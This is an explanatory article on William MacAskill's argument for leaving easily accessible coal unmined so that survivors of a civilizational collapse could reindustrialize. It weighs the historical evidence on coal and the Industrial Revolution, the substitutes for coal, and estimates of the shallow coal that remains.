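# Keeping easily accessible coal in the ground so a collapsed civilization can reindustrialize

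## What is the argument for leaving coal to a future civilization?

Coal powered the first Industrial Revolution, and a society that had lost its industry might need coal to rebuild it. If a catastrophe wrecked industrial society but left survivors, their descendants could mine only the coal that earlier generations had not burned. William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), made this argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He gave it as a reason to stop mining coal, separate from climate change. In a Big Issue interview, *Act now to stop Terminator future, says ethicist William MacAskill*, he said that humanity would need coal to reindustrialize after civilization was destroyed, so people today should leave some in the ground.

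Here, a civilizational collapse means a worldwide loss of industrial society that leaves some people alive. Reindustrialization is a second transition from a farming society to one that runs on machines and abundant energy. An unrecovered collapse is one after which humanity never reindustrializes. Easily accessible coal is coal that people with pre-industrial tools could find, dig and move.

### Why an unrecovered collapse would matter so much

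MacAskill is a longtermist. In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit he co-founded, he defined longtermism as the view that making the long-term future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". He bases this view on three claims: future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and people alive now can affect how their lives go. On his low estimate, in which humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, roughly a thousand people will live in the future for every person alive today. He is less willing to defend the stronger view that the long-term future matters more than anything else, but the coal argument doesn't require it. If the long-term future matters a good deal, and burning coal makes it worse, then there is a reason to burn less, though this doesn't settle how much anyone should give up to do so.

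Extinction is the obvious way to lose a long future. MacAskill illustrates this with a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* retells. In a world of 10 billion people, a nuclear war that kills 9 billion is much worse than peace, and one that kills all 10 billion is worse still. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was bigger than the difference between peace and the smaller war, contrary to the natural guess. His reason was that the larger war also rules out everyone who would have lived afterwards.

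An unrecovered collapse falls somewhere between Parfit's two wars. People would survive it, and their descendants might go on farming for thousands of centuries. But a farming world supports far fewer people than an industrial one, most of them would live with the hunger and disease that were common before industry, and they would have no way to spot an asteroid, let alone deflect it. Most of what a longtermist hopes for would be missing. That is why MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that lengthening civilization's life means making sure both that humanity does not go extinct and that civilization "doesn't irrecoverably collapse".

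In one respect, the case against an unrecovered collapse is easier to accept than the case against extinction. Some people see no moral loss in future people never existing. MacAskill disagrees, but he admits that the question belongs to one of the hardest areas of moral philosophy. The coal argument depends less on the answer, because many generations would still live after an unrecovered collapse, in a poorer world than they could have had.

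### The six premises

Broken into steps, the case in the book's chapter on collapse goes like this:

1. A catastrophe could bring down industrial society everywhere and still leave survivors.
2. The survivors or their descendants would probably regain farming.
3. Getting from farming back to industry would be much harder without a cheap, concentrated fuel.
4. Easily accessible coal is the fuel best suited to the job.
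5. People are using it up.
6. Leaving more of it in the ground would raise the odds of recovery.

MacAskill is fairly confident in premises 1 and 2. He thinks humans are hard to wipe out, and in Astral Codex Ten's summary, he expects some people to survive each of the disasters he considers. New Zealand is an unlikely target for bombing, and climate patterns would shield it from most of a nuclear winter. In a plague, a few countries might close their borders quickly enough to survive. He also thinks that people rebuild, and his main example is Hiroshima. After the atomic bomb of August 1945, power returned to some areas within a day and to all surviving homes within four months. A limited rail service ran the day after the attack, and a streetcar line was running within three days. The Bank of Japan, 380 meters from the point directly beneath the explosion, reopened within two days.

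Hiroshima is good evidence that people do not give up after a disaster, but weaker evidence about a worldwide collapse, because the city could draw on the rest of Japan for engineers, cable and rolling stock. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no such outside help. MacAskill's reason for expecting farming to return is more relevant to their situation. Unlike the first farmers, they would start with the seeds of modern crops, which breeders have improved enormously, and they would know that agriculture was possible even if every knowledgeable farmer had died.

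MacAskill is less confident about premise 3. According to the review, reindustrialization is his biggest worry about recovery, and he doubts the engines more than the heat. Charcoal, made from wood, burns hot enough to replace coal in many uses, and Brazil's steel industry apparently runs on it. But MacAskill writes that "it's not clear whether we would be able to redevelop" the efficient engines that would turn charcoal into useful motion. The first steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, and he quotes the science writer Lewis Dartnell on the loop that followed, in which coal, iron and steam engines each helped to produce more of the others. MacAskill is arguing that nobody should count on a charcoal-fired industrial revolution, not that one is impossible.

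The support for premise 4 is similar. The only observed industrialization from scratch, Britain's, ran on coal. This one case shows that coal was sufficient, along with whatever else Britain had at the time, but it can't show that coal was necessary. No one has shown that any of the alternatives would be sufficient.

He states premise 5 without qualification. The review paraphrases him as saying that humanity has already exhausted most of the surface coal that is easy to mine, and that a few big deposits near the surface remain. Surface coal is coal near enough to the surface to be dug from an open pit instead of a shaft, and a modern open pit can go far deeper than people could dig with picks and baskets. A deposit can therefore count as surface coal without being easily accessible in the sense required for premise 4.

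That leaves premise 6, on which MacAskill is tentative. He wants the remaining deposits left alone *in case* distant descendants need them. The size of the benefit is easier to think about with a little notation. Let *p* be the chance of a civilizational collapse, *r*₀ the chance of recovering from it if mining goes on as now, *r*₁ the chance of recovering if more coal stays in the ground, and *V* the value of the long future that recovery would make possible. Then the expected benefit of leaving the coal is roughly

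*p* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) × *V*.

For a longtermist, *V* is enormous, so even a small improvement in the odds of recovery can seem worthwhile. But MacAskill thinks recovery is likely overall, which limits how much leaving coal could improve the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that survivors would have a 90% chance of reindustrializing on the present course. Leaving coal in the ground could then add at most ten percentage points, and only if lack of coal were the sole possible obstacle. The argument therefore works best for someone who shares MacAskill's optimism about crops, knowledge and human persistence but is pessimistic about fuel.

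The review also reports a suggestion that "there might be enough coal left to industrialize one more time, but that's it." This is more optimistic about the next survivors than premise 5 first sounds. If it is right, a collapse tomorrow would leave them with the coal they need. Continued mining would reduce that remaining stock before any collapse, and would make it more certain that a civilization that recovered once and then collapsed again would have no coal left to start from. This is why MacAskill advises, seemingly half-seriously, that we tell our descendants to get it right next time.

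### A second reason to stop mining

MacAskill adds this argument to the climate case for leaving coal in the ground. In Astral Codex Ten's account, climate change remains the main reason to stop mining coal, and saving the last near-surface deposits is a secondary one. Big Issue likewise reports him saying that the point of leaving coal in the ground is "not solely" to keep carbon out of the atmosphere.

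MacAskill needs coal depletion to be a second reason, separate from climate change, because he doubts that warming would itself bring civilization down. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he accepts that climate change would hurt poor tropical countries badly and calls this a colossal injustice, but adds that "it's hard to see how even this could lead directly to civilisational collapse". Farmers could adapt to some degree, temperate regions would suffer less, and thawing would open up land at higher latitudes. Coal depletion matters only if something else, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, has already caused a collapse, because it then makes recovery harder.

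The two reasons also support different policies. A tonne of coal from a deep shaft does about as much harm to the climate as a similar tonne from a shallow seam, but it matters little for recovery, since survivors with hand tools could never have reached it. A power station that captured all its carbon would meet the climate objection but would still use up coal that survivors might need. The policies overlap a good deal, because replacing coal with clean energy serves both ends, and the book lists fossil fuel depletion with climate change and biosecurity among the areas where people can take "robustly good actions". But someone who cared only about recovery would give priority to protecting accessible coal, which a climate campaigner has no particular reason to do.

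### From national decline to recovery

People worried about running out of coal long before anyone worried about rebuilding a collapsed civilization without it. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons linked "the progress of the nation", as his subtitle put it, to the probable exhaustion of its coal mines. He worried that coal would become expensive, not that Britain would have none. In the preface, he called the mines "literally inexhaustible" and wrote that although the country might one day have to pay dearly for fuel, "it will never be positively wanting".

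On 17 April 1866, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a Member of Parliament, cited Jevons's book in a House of Commons debate on the malt tax. According to Hansard's *House Of Commons*, the official report, Mill was seconding an amendment that asked Parliament to pay down the national debt before it gave up any revenue. He summarized Jevons's conclusion that if consumption kept growing at its current rate, within three generations at most no workable coal would remain nearer the surface than 4,000 feet. Coal from that depth would cost so much that British manufacturers could not compete with countries that had richer coalfields. Mill argued that the living and the next generation or two might therefore be the only ones with any chance of paying off the debt. He compared the nation to a man who inherits a mortgaged estate whose main asset is a mine that is certain to run out in his lifetime.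 Mill said such a man would act dishonorably if he spent the proceeds on "riotous living" and left his children the mortgage.

Parts of the speech resemble modern longtermism. Mill quoted the old joke, "Why should we sacrifice anything for posterity; what has posterity done for us?", and answered it seriously. He said that what earlier generations handed down "is lent to us, Sir, not given", and that the living have a duty to pass it on with interest. *When John Stuart Mill Cited William Stanley Jevons*, published on socialscience.international, recounts that three days later Jevons marveled in his journal that a great philosopher had quoted him in Parliament.

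Mill assumed that Britain would burn its coal, and he wanted Britain to leave its heirs a smaller debt in exchange. Some modern admirers have presented him as an early advocate of keeping coal in the ground, but he did not ask for that. The public debate that followed also assumed the coal would be burned. A letter in The Spectator of 28 April observed that everyone seemed to expect exhaustion of the coal, within a century or so, to mean "something like national ruin". Another, in the issue of 12 May, held that the living owed posterity only "the utmost possible economy" in using coal.

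The Victorians feared that one country would lose its lead, so they saw rich coalfields abroad as a threat. For MacAskill those coalfields would be a help, because he cares whether anyone, anywhere, can start again. Mill's remedy does not solve MacAskill's problem. A nation that burns its coal can compensate its heirs with lower debts, or with railways and schools, as long as the society that values those things continues. A civilizational collapse would wipe out the national accounts and most of the machinery, but coal left in the ground would survive.

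Almost all of the newer worry appears a century later in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), by the British astronomer Fred Hoyle. He argued that if humans failed, no other species could take our place, because we have used up, or soon will have, the coal, oil and high-grade ores it would need. Without them, he wrote, "no species however competent can make the long climb" to high technology. He called this "a one-shot affair" and thought the same would hold on every other inhabited planet. Hoyle treats the climb without fossil fuels as impossible, while MacAskill calls it uncertain. Hoyle also treats the exhaustion as nearly complete, which leaves nothing to conserve. His argument gives a reason to act only if one believes that some of the coal is still there and that the amount left makes a difference.

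MacAskill seems to have added that step fairly late. In his 2020 draft of the opening of *What We Owe The Future*, he already lists permanent collapse beside extinction and favors clean energy, but the reason he gives for clean energy is the climate. *Should we buy coal mines?* (Halstead, 2022) reports that by 2022 he had suggested at the Effective Altruism Global conference that donors might buy a coal mine to keep the coal in the ground. On 1 August, two weeks before the book came out, MacAskill (2022) wrote on Twitter about recovery with the proviso "unless we've used up all fossil fuels". He added that the only other detailed treatment of the subject he knew of was a 2015 essay by Dartnell, which "unfortunately concludes" that reindustrializing without those fuels would be difficult.

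## Could a society industrialize again without coal?

Lewis Dartnell, whose essay MacAskill cited on Twitter, is an astrobiologist who wrote *The Knowledge*, a popular guide to rebuilding technology from scratch. The essay, *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015), is less bleak than MacAskill's summary of it. The Long Now Foundation reports Dartnell's answer as "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". He later told 80,000 Hours that the lack of coal was only a supposition, which might hold if the collapse came a century or two from now or if the survivors lived nowhere near an open pit. He thinks plenty of coal remains within reach today, so the essay describes a harder case than the one he expects.

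### How coal, iron and steam fed each other

British miners dug the shallow coal first, and their pits flooded as they went deeper. At 90 to 150 feet, horses, windmills and waterwheels could no longer keep the pits drained, according to a history of the industry quoted in Wrigley's *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010). Steam engines pumped the water out, so miners could reach more coal. Ironmasters learned to smelt with that coal, but they first had to turn it into coke, which is almost pure carbon, as ACOUP's *Collections* (2020) explains. Cheaper iron went into more engines, and later into the rails that carried coal to its buyers. Dartnell adds that engineers learned to build efficient engines by building and running inefficient ones.

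By Wrigley's figures, an early steam engine burned 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, so only about 0.4% of the heat became useful work. This hardly mattered at a coal mine, where the fuel lay next to the engine. Wood would have been much harder to supply. Wrigley estimates that two tons of dry wood give as much heat as one ton of coal, and that an acre of pre-industrial woodland grew one or two tons of dry wood a year. A ten-horsepower engine running day and night for a year would have used up a year's growth from roughly three to five and a half square miles of woodland. Dartnell has this problem in mind when he asks, in a passage reprinted in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), whether a society without easily mined coal would ever get to test such wasteful prototypes.

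In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, MacAskill mistakenly has "steam turbines" pumping out the first mines. The pump was Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, in which steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed a piston down. Practical steam turbines arrived in the 1880s. The mistake doesn't affect the argument about the loop, but it makes the first step look harder than it was. Good smiths and founders could copy a Newcomen engine, while a turbine needs precisely shaped blades that spin at great speed.

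Newcomen built his engine to drain deep, flooded pits. Survivors digging coal at the surface would have less water to drain, and they could burn the coal for heat in forges, kilns and hearths without an engine. England long used coal this way. Coal already supplied about half of the country's energy in the decade before Newcomen's engine, and Soft Machines' *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels* cites an estimate that even in 1800 only a tenth of English coal went to steam engines.

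Easily accessible coal might also remove the reason to build engines. Wrigley notes that no other industry had as acute a drainage problem as coal mining, and that the early engines were worth running only where coal was very cheap. In Britain, the demand for steam arose because shallow coal ran out. Survivors would depend less on that accident because they could already know that engines were possible and worth improving. An open pit would also supply cheap fuel for a crude prototype as well as a deep mine would.

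### The historians' dispute

E. A. Wrigley argues that no country could have industrialized without an energy source that wasn't limited by plant growth. He calls earlier economies "organic" because almost all their energy came from plants, as food for workers, fodder for animals and wood for fires, which all competed for the same land. In England and Wales, coal's share of energy use rose from 11% in the 1560s to 79% in the first decade of the 1800s and 92% in the 1850s, while energy use per person rose almost fivefold. Italians in the 1860s still used slightly less energy per person than the English had three centuries earlier.

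The Dutch example suggests that industrializing without coal would be hard. The Dutch built an energy-rich economy on peat in the seventeenth century, and may have burned nearly half their peat within a hundred years, according to an estimate in *From wood to fossil fueled civilizations*, Friedemann's notes on a later book by Wrigley. By the eighteenth century, their growth had faltered.

The economic historian Robert Allen also gives coal a major role in explaining the Industrial Revolution, but for a different reason. He argues that British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labor paid for itself in Britain before it did elsewhere. After a collapse, workers would probably be scarce and wages high, but survivors might lack cheap fuel.

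*Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (Clark and Jacks, 2007) reached nearly the opposite view from Wrigley's by studying the rents that mine operators paid to landowners. If deeper coal had been much more expensive to dig, the owners of easy seams could have demanded high rents, or left the coal in the ground while its value rose. An earlier draft drew on more than 200 leases from north-east England, in which rents averaged only about a tenth of the price at the pithead. When Clark and Jacks simulated a coalfield with steeply rising costs, the rents for the 1740s were about ten times the real ones. An alliance of coal producers was also paying some owners to keep their pits closed. St Anthony's colliery, near the Tyne, stood idle for 42 years in return for £300 a year. Clark and Jacks concluded that coal output could have expanded at any time before 1760, and that England's coal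 reserves added a negligible amount to its incomes.

This is good evidence about Georgian England but weaker evidence about survivors of a collapse, because the leases begin in the 1730s, some twenty years after Newcomen's first steam engine. They suggest that deep coal cost little more than shallow coal for people who already had steam pumps. A society draining its mines with buckets and horses would be in the position of miners before 1712.

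Other historians also give coal a smaller role. Deirdre McCloskey left it off her 1981 list of the sectors the Industrial Revolution transformed, and Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* cites Joel Mokyr for the view that the revolution did not depend on coal. Mokyr gives more weight to the growth and spread of useful knowledge. Andreas Malm, in *Fossil Capital* (2016), stresses that the early cotton mills ran on water. He argues that owners switched to steam because it let them build in towns, where they could find and control workers more easily, not because they had run short of rivers.

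The broadest statistical evidence supports coal's importance to industrialization. In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021) tracked the size of European cities from 1300 to 1900. Cities near coalfields grew no faster than others before 1750, but substantially faster afterward. Because growing cities might have looked harder for coal, they also used distance from Carboniferous rock, which no city could have influenced. The result shows that industry concentrated near coal when it was available, but can't show what Europe would have done without it.

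These works all predate *What We Owe the Future* and address the first Industrial Revolution, but their dispute bears on MacAskill's question about a second. If Mokyr is right that knowledge was the limiting factor, survivors with libraries would start well ahead of Georgian Britain, but if Wrigley is right, the land would still limit how much they could produce.

### How much woodland would replace Britain's coal?

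Wrigley's figures allow an estimate of that limit. He gives the heat of coal as 8,000 kilocalories per kilogram and that of dry wood as 4,200, a ratio of 1.9, which he reasonably rounds to two. If an acre of woodland grows one or two tons of wood a year, it takes one or two acres to replace each ton of coal burned annually. Great Britain covers about 57 million acres.

| | Around 1800 | 1850s |
|---|---|---|
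| British coal output (million tons a year) | 15 | 74 |
| Dry wood giving the same heat (million tons a year) | 30 | 148 |
| Woodland needed (million acres) | 15–30 | 74–148 |
| Share of Britain's land, burning wood | 26–53% | 130–260% |
| Share of Britain's land, burning charcoal | 53–106% | 260–520% |

The last row is calculated as if making charcoal wastes half of the wood's heat, but traditional methods usually waste more. Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise* puts the figure for 1800 at 15 million acres, which matches the low end of the range for wood. Replacing the coal would have been very difficult for Britain in 1800, and by the 1850s the country did not have enough land to do it.

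The land needed depends heavily on the yield, though. According to Dartnell's essay, a hectare of coppice (trees cut to the stump and left to resprout) yields as much energy a year as five to ten tonnes of coal, about four times Wrigley's figure. At that rate, replacing Britain's coal of the 1850s would take only a third to two-thirds of the country's land. Dartnell's figure looks optimistic, because Wrigley cites present-day yields for northern European forests of 3 to 8 tons of dry wood per hectare, equivalent to at most four tons of coal. Survivors would probably need fast-growing crops on good land to reach Dartnell's range.

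Survivors could industrialize on a smaller scale than Victorian Britain and use more land than one island has. Even 148 million acres is less than the area of Texas. A catastrophe that killed most people would also free a great deal of farmland, which Dartnell expects forest to cover again within a decade or two. As the population recovered, it would need that land for food again. Dartnell says this competition for land was already raising fuel prices in Elizabethan Britain.

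Wood would also be hard to transport because it is spread across a forest. A coal mine is in one place, so a single canal or railway can serve it, and the traffic pays for building it. Wrigley estimates that supplying late seventeenth-century London with firewood would have taken about 1,250 square miles of woodland, plus more land to feed the horses that hauled it. Starting industry on wood looks feasible on these numbers, but growing to the scale of the 1850s would require a small population with a lot of forest and good water transport.

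### Substitutes for heat, motion and electricity

Ironmaking is the use of coal that charcoal would have the most trouble replacing. In seventeenth-century England, making a ton of bar iron took about 30 tons of dry wood. Wrigley calculates that if half of Britain had been covered in trees, ironmasters could have made perhaps 1¼ million tons a year. British pig iron output reached that amount by the late 1830s.

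But later charcoal furnaces used much less wood. Fifty American furnaces surveyed in 1878 used an average of four cords per ton of pig iron (Straka and Ramer 2010). Local woodland grew about one cord per acre each year, so four acres could supply enough wood for a ton of pig iron a year indefinitely. Wrigley's figures imply 15 to 30 acres for a ton of bar iron. Pig iron needs further heating to become bar iron, but the gap is still large. At the American rate, making 1¼ million tons of pig iron a year would take 5 million acres, less than a tenth of Britain. The land didn't have to be stripped bare, either. The National Park Service describes how a furnace with about 6,000 acres could be supplied by cutting one part at a time and returning to it 20 years later.

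Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that the Brazilian steelmakers MacAskill mentions get their charcoal from managed forests. They also have trucks, chainsaws and engineers from an industrial economy, so their example is stronger evidence that charcoal works in a furnace than that survivors of a collapse could organize a supply of it.

Concentrated sunlight is a weaker substitute. Mirrors are fairly easy to make, and enough of them can boil water for a steam engine. But Dartnell concedes, in a passage from Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), that it is hard to reach blast-furnace temperatures with mirrors and that they depend heavily on the climate. Sunlight also doesn't supply the carbon needed to remove oxygen from iron ore, so ironmaking would still need a carbon source such as charcoal.

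Scrap metal would reduce the need for smelting. The iron people have already mined is still around, mostly in cities. Survivors could melt sound pieces, and Dartnell points out that even badly corroded metal would make a rich ore a thousand years later. Using scrap would save mining and some fuel, but survivors would still need fuel to heat it.

Falling water is the best proven alternative to coal for producing motion. It supplied a tiny share of England's energy, and water and wind together, including sails, never supplied more than about 3%. That share understates water's usefulness, because a waterwheel turns a good part of its energy into motion, while an early steam engine wasted nearly all of its fuel. Water could run mills, hammers and furnace bellows. But factories that use it must be built beside rivers, which can freeze or run low. Windmills can stand in more places but work only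 when the wind blows.

Vehicles are harder to keep running. During the world wars, Europeans short of petrol ran cars on wood gas. A burner on the vehicle made the gas by heating wood with too little air to burn it fully. Wood gas needs no oil, but it needs a working internal combustion engine, and maintaining the vehicle means replacing precisely machined engine parts and rubber tires.

A recovering society might get electricity early. Dartnell imagines a medieval-looking windmill turning a generator, which would take magnets, copper wire and knowledge that medieval millers lacked. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who worked on recovery from collapse under Dartnell's supervision, cites a traditional windmill that produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. By her figures, the average European's way of life takes about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of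 energy a year and the average American's about 90,000. Matching those levels would take roughly one or two windmills per person, but a society could run lights, telegraphs and some machine tools on far less energy. Solar panels would have to wait, because they need silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips.

Dartnell thinks the best prospect is a place such as Scandinavia or Canada, where fast streams could drive generators and large forests could supply heat. Geoffrey Ozin and Paul Duchesne, two chemists writing in Advanced Science News, are more confident. They think people could have industrialized without fossil fuels, though more slowly and with a smaller world population. However, they give few figures, and they imagine a functioning eighteenth-century society rather than one recovering from collapse.

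### What surviving books and machines would change

Survivors might know what they were looking for, unlike the people Dartnell's loop describes. James Watt's separate condenser, patented in 1769, cut coal use to about a quarter of that of Newcomen's engine, and a diagram of it could save survivors the half-century between the two engines. They would also need an accurately bored cylinder, which salvaged tools might let them make. Rodriguez notes that the first precise metal screw threads took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, and that a single long screw from an old lathe could help make many more.

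Rodriguez wrote the most detailed estimate of how long recovery would take, in a draft from 2019 and 2020. She assumes that survivors lose even farming but regain it quickly, and that the conditions for an industrial revolution then take about 10,000 years to arise, as they did the first time. She then adjusts for what survivors would inherit. Natural resources and leftover objects together multiply the speed of recovery by 0.5 to 1.5, surviving knowledge by 1.1 to 2, faster population growth by 1.1 to 3, and inherited institutions and values by 5 to 10. Hostility to technology might slow recovery slightly, multiplying its speed by 0.9 to 1. Together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years. If Britain was very lucky to industrialize when it did, her range becomes 1,000 to 33,000 years.

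She then considers whether a natural disaster would wipe out humanity before it recovers. Estimating that risk from the long survival of the genus *Homo*, she puts the odds of recovery between 97% and 99.99%. With a much higher extinction rate, the highest that fits comfortably with the record of *Homo sapiens* alone, the odds in her pessimistic case fall to between 32% and 93%.

Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, the factor she calls very speculative. Without that factor, the same calculation gives roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years instead of 100 to 3,700. Her model is also more optimistic about fuel than it looks, because scarce resources can at worst halve the pace of recovery but never stop it. Wrigley, by contrast, argues that an economy without fossil fuel can grow only up to a limit.

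Rodriguez bases this partly on charcoal and partly on the remaining coal. Her example is the North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in the United States, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, more than all of Britain mined in a year in the 1850s. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she described coal of this kind as something "you could just dig out with a shovel". But the mine's output depends on enormous machines, so it is little evidence of how much coal people could dig with shovels. When she published the draft, more than two years after writing it, she warned that parts were probably substantially wrong. She had also come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming might make farming much harder for a very long time.

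Rodriguez bases her case that knowledge would survive on the number of libraries. The world has about 2.6 million, some 80,000 of them in countries with very dry regions that would probably escape a nuclear war, and books can last for centuries in such climates. Dartnell is less reassured, because library books mostly describe how to do things with an industrial economy already in place. Skills passed from person to person can also die out when few people practice them. Rodriguez herself reports that Europeans mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon was standing in Rome the whole time, and that people on one Pacific island forgot how to make seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave.

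Some people go further and doubt that anyone could rebuild present technology. Hoyle doubted it because the necessary fuels and ores would be gone. Another difficulty is that making modern products requires other modern products. The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore himself, and the Long Now Foundation reports that it worked for thirty seconds. A chip factory would be far harder to build from scratch, but reindustrialization doesn't require chips. A society with steel, engines, electricity and germ theory would have escaped most of what makes an unrecovered collapse so bad, and it could support the large population of specialists that harder technologies need.

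A society that rebuilt on coal could also get stuck relying on it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Rodriguez, described a society that finds the easy oil and gas gone, never manages to make solar panels or nuclear reactors, and has to keep burning coal while the climate warms. Rodriguez agreed that this was one of the most plausible routes to stagnation.

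## How much easily accessible coal is left?

MacAskill thinks most of the easily mined surface coal is already gone. Geological surveys don't directly measure how much is left, because they count coal that is useful to companies with modern machines. Survivors with picks could use only some of that coal, though they could also use some that the surveys leave out.

### What the official figures count

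Resources are all the coal thought to exist in a form that someone could mine, now or later. Reserves are the part that a company could mine and sell at a profit today, and they can be far smaller. *Coal Beneath Federal Lands in the United States*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) report by Shaffer, Johnston and Kinney (2026), estimates that there are 355.8 billion short tons of available resources under federal land outside Alaska, but only 4.2 billion short tons of reserves. A short ton is 2,000 pounds, or about 0.9 tonnes.

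To get the larger figure, USGS geologists start with all coal less than 6,000 feet deep, in seams more than 14 inches thick for the better grades and 30 inches for the poorer ones. They subtract coal that miners have already dug, left as pillars or made impossible to extract. They also subtract coal that land-use or environmental rules put off limits, and coal that doesn't suit modern mining methods, such as thin seams and coal that has weathered near the surface. The reserves figure is small partly because it includes only coal inside a permit area or an active mining operation.

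Some of these exclusions would matter much less after a collapse. A foot-thick seam in a riverbank is worthless to a mining company but could supply a village blacksmith for years, and nobody would enforce national park boundaries.

Coal reserves can also shrink for reasons other than mining. *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, 2016) traces estimates of the world's hard coal, the higher-energy grades that hold about 90% of the energy in all coal. In the 1960s, estimated reserves were enough for more than 900 years at the rate of mining then. By the mid-2010s, they were down to about 100 years' worth. Mining accounted for up to 80% of the fall since 2000, and the rest came from causes such as better data, stricter definitions and changes in machinery. As machines grew, companies favored seams with simple geology, and many seams that needed a lot of hand labor stopped counting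 as reserves. Modern mining technology contributed to a 90% cut in Germany's assessed reserves. Some of the coal dropped from reserves in this way might suit survivors well, though much of it is too deep.

Coal also varies in rank, meaning how far heat and pressure have altered it underground. The ranks run from lignite through subbituminous and bituminous coal to anthracite. A pound of lignite gives less than 8,300 British thermal units of heat, while a pound of bituminous coal gives at least 11,500. Any rank can heat a kiln or a boiler, but making coke for conventional ironmaking requires coal that softens, swells and hardens again when heated, usually bituminous coal.

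### The largest American coalfield

The US Interior Department said in a press release that the coal under federal land could supply the whole country for at least 600 years at the current rate of consumption. Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Eyes Massive Coal Reserves Under Federal Lands* calls that coal reserves, but only the figure for coal resources gives a supply of close to 600 years. The federal reserves would last about eight years at the rate the whole country mined coal in 2024.

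Shaffer and colleagues list the method, output and reserves of each of the 34 mines on federal land, but they don't divide the resources into surface and underground coal. The figures for the 23 surface mines add up to 94% of the 34 mines' reserves and 90% of their 2024 output.

The closest thing to an estimate of surface-minable coal resources is the USGS total for the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana, which includes only coal under less than 500 feet of cover. That total is 180.9 billion short tons, about half of the national figure. For many other western fields, the geologists counted coal down to 3,000 feet, which is far too deep for an open pit.

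This basin is strong evidence against the idea that most surface coal of every kind is gone. Mining between 2015 and 2024 removed 2.6 billion short tons, about 1.4% of the coal there at the start of that period. The basin is consistent with the other half of MacAskill's claim, that a few big deposits near the surface remain. It can't show how much is left worldwide, since China alone mines more than half of the world's coal.

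The remaining coal is also likely to be harder to dig than the coal already burned, because companies usually mine the cheapest coal first. *Coal supply and cost under technological and environmental uncertainty* (Chan 2008) modeled American mining and estimated that meeting projected demand would cost less than $15 a ton for the first ten years, but $15 to $90 a ton after sixty years. The percentage of all coal still in the ground therefore probably overstates how much of the easily accessible coal is left.

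### From an open pit to a shovel

Overburden is the soil and rock that miners must remove to reach a coal seam. In the Powder River Basin, they clear it with draglines, giant excavators that drag a bucket along the ground on cables. The seams there are thick enough to make this worthwhile. The cover photograph of the USGS report shows an electric shovel mining a seam taller than the shovel.

A rough calculation shows how much the overburden would matter to people without such machines. Suppose one laborer can dig and cart away five cubic meters of soft ground a day. Uncovering one square meter of a seam under ten meters of soil then takes two days. That exposes about 13 tonnes of coal if the seam is ten meters thick, which is an excellent return, but only 1.3 tonnes if it is one meter thick. Under 500 feet of cover, the same square meter takes a month, assuming soft ground all the way down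 and ignoring the work of lifting out the spoil and keeping the pit dry. The 500-foot limit is also more than three times the depth at which British miners came to need steam power to drain their pits.

So 180.9 billion short tons is an upper limit on the basin's easily accessible coal, and the true figure could be a small fraction of it. The USGS report doesn't break the coal down by depth within the top 500 feet, so it doesn't show how much is easy to reach. Survivors wouldn't have to strip away the ground if they could find a hillside where a seam comes to the surface and follow it in.

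Abandoned mines could help the survivors. A pit that was working on the day of the collapse would have an exposed seam at the bottom and a road down to it, so the survivors would not have to repeat digging that had taken draglines years. The North Antelope Rochelle mine, Rodriguez's example of coal within reach of a shovel, still produced 59.8 million short tons in 2024 and has 1.3 billion tons of reserves.

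Abandoned pits might not stay useful, though. Once the pumps stop, a pit that reaches below the water table begins to fill, and its walls can slump over the coal. Companies may also have reclaimed the pit before the collapse, as American law requires. Reclamation usually means putting the overburden back and planting over it, which can bury the exposed edge of any remaining coal. This complicates MacAskill's argument, because although ending coal mining would leave more coal in the ground, most of the open pits that give access to it would be flooded or buried a century later.

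### How many industrial revolutions is that?

Survivors would need far less coal than the modern world does. For a rough comparison, take the Powder River Basin's 180.9 billion short tons, which is 164 billion tonnes. According to Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, surface mines usually recover about 80% of the coal they work, which leaves 131 billion tonnes. The basin's federal mines dug about 185 million tonnes in 2024, and at that rate the stock would last around 700 years. If it had to supply the whole world, which mined 9.1 billion tonnes in 2025 according to the IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026), it would last 14. (The IEA is the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body.)

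Britain mined about 2.6 billion tons of coal from 1750 to 1850, according to an estimate based on Wrigley's output figures. The estimate assumes that Britain mined 15 million tons in every year before 1800, which is too high, and that output then grew steadily to 74 million tons by 1850, which is also a little high. The world now mines 2.6 billion tons every three and a half months.

By weight, the basin could therefore supply about 50 times as much coal as Britain mined between 1750 and 1850. Subbituminous coal gives less heat per ton, and at the bottom of its range the figure is closer to 30, so survivors would need only about 3% of the basin's coal to match the heat Britain got from coal in that century. The reserves of the 23 federal surface mines alone weigh more than all the coal Britain mined in that period, but at the 2024 rate companies will exhaust them in about 17 years.

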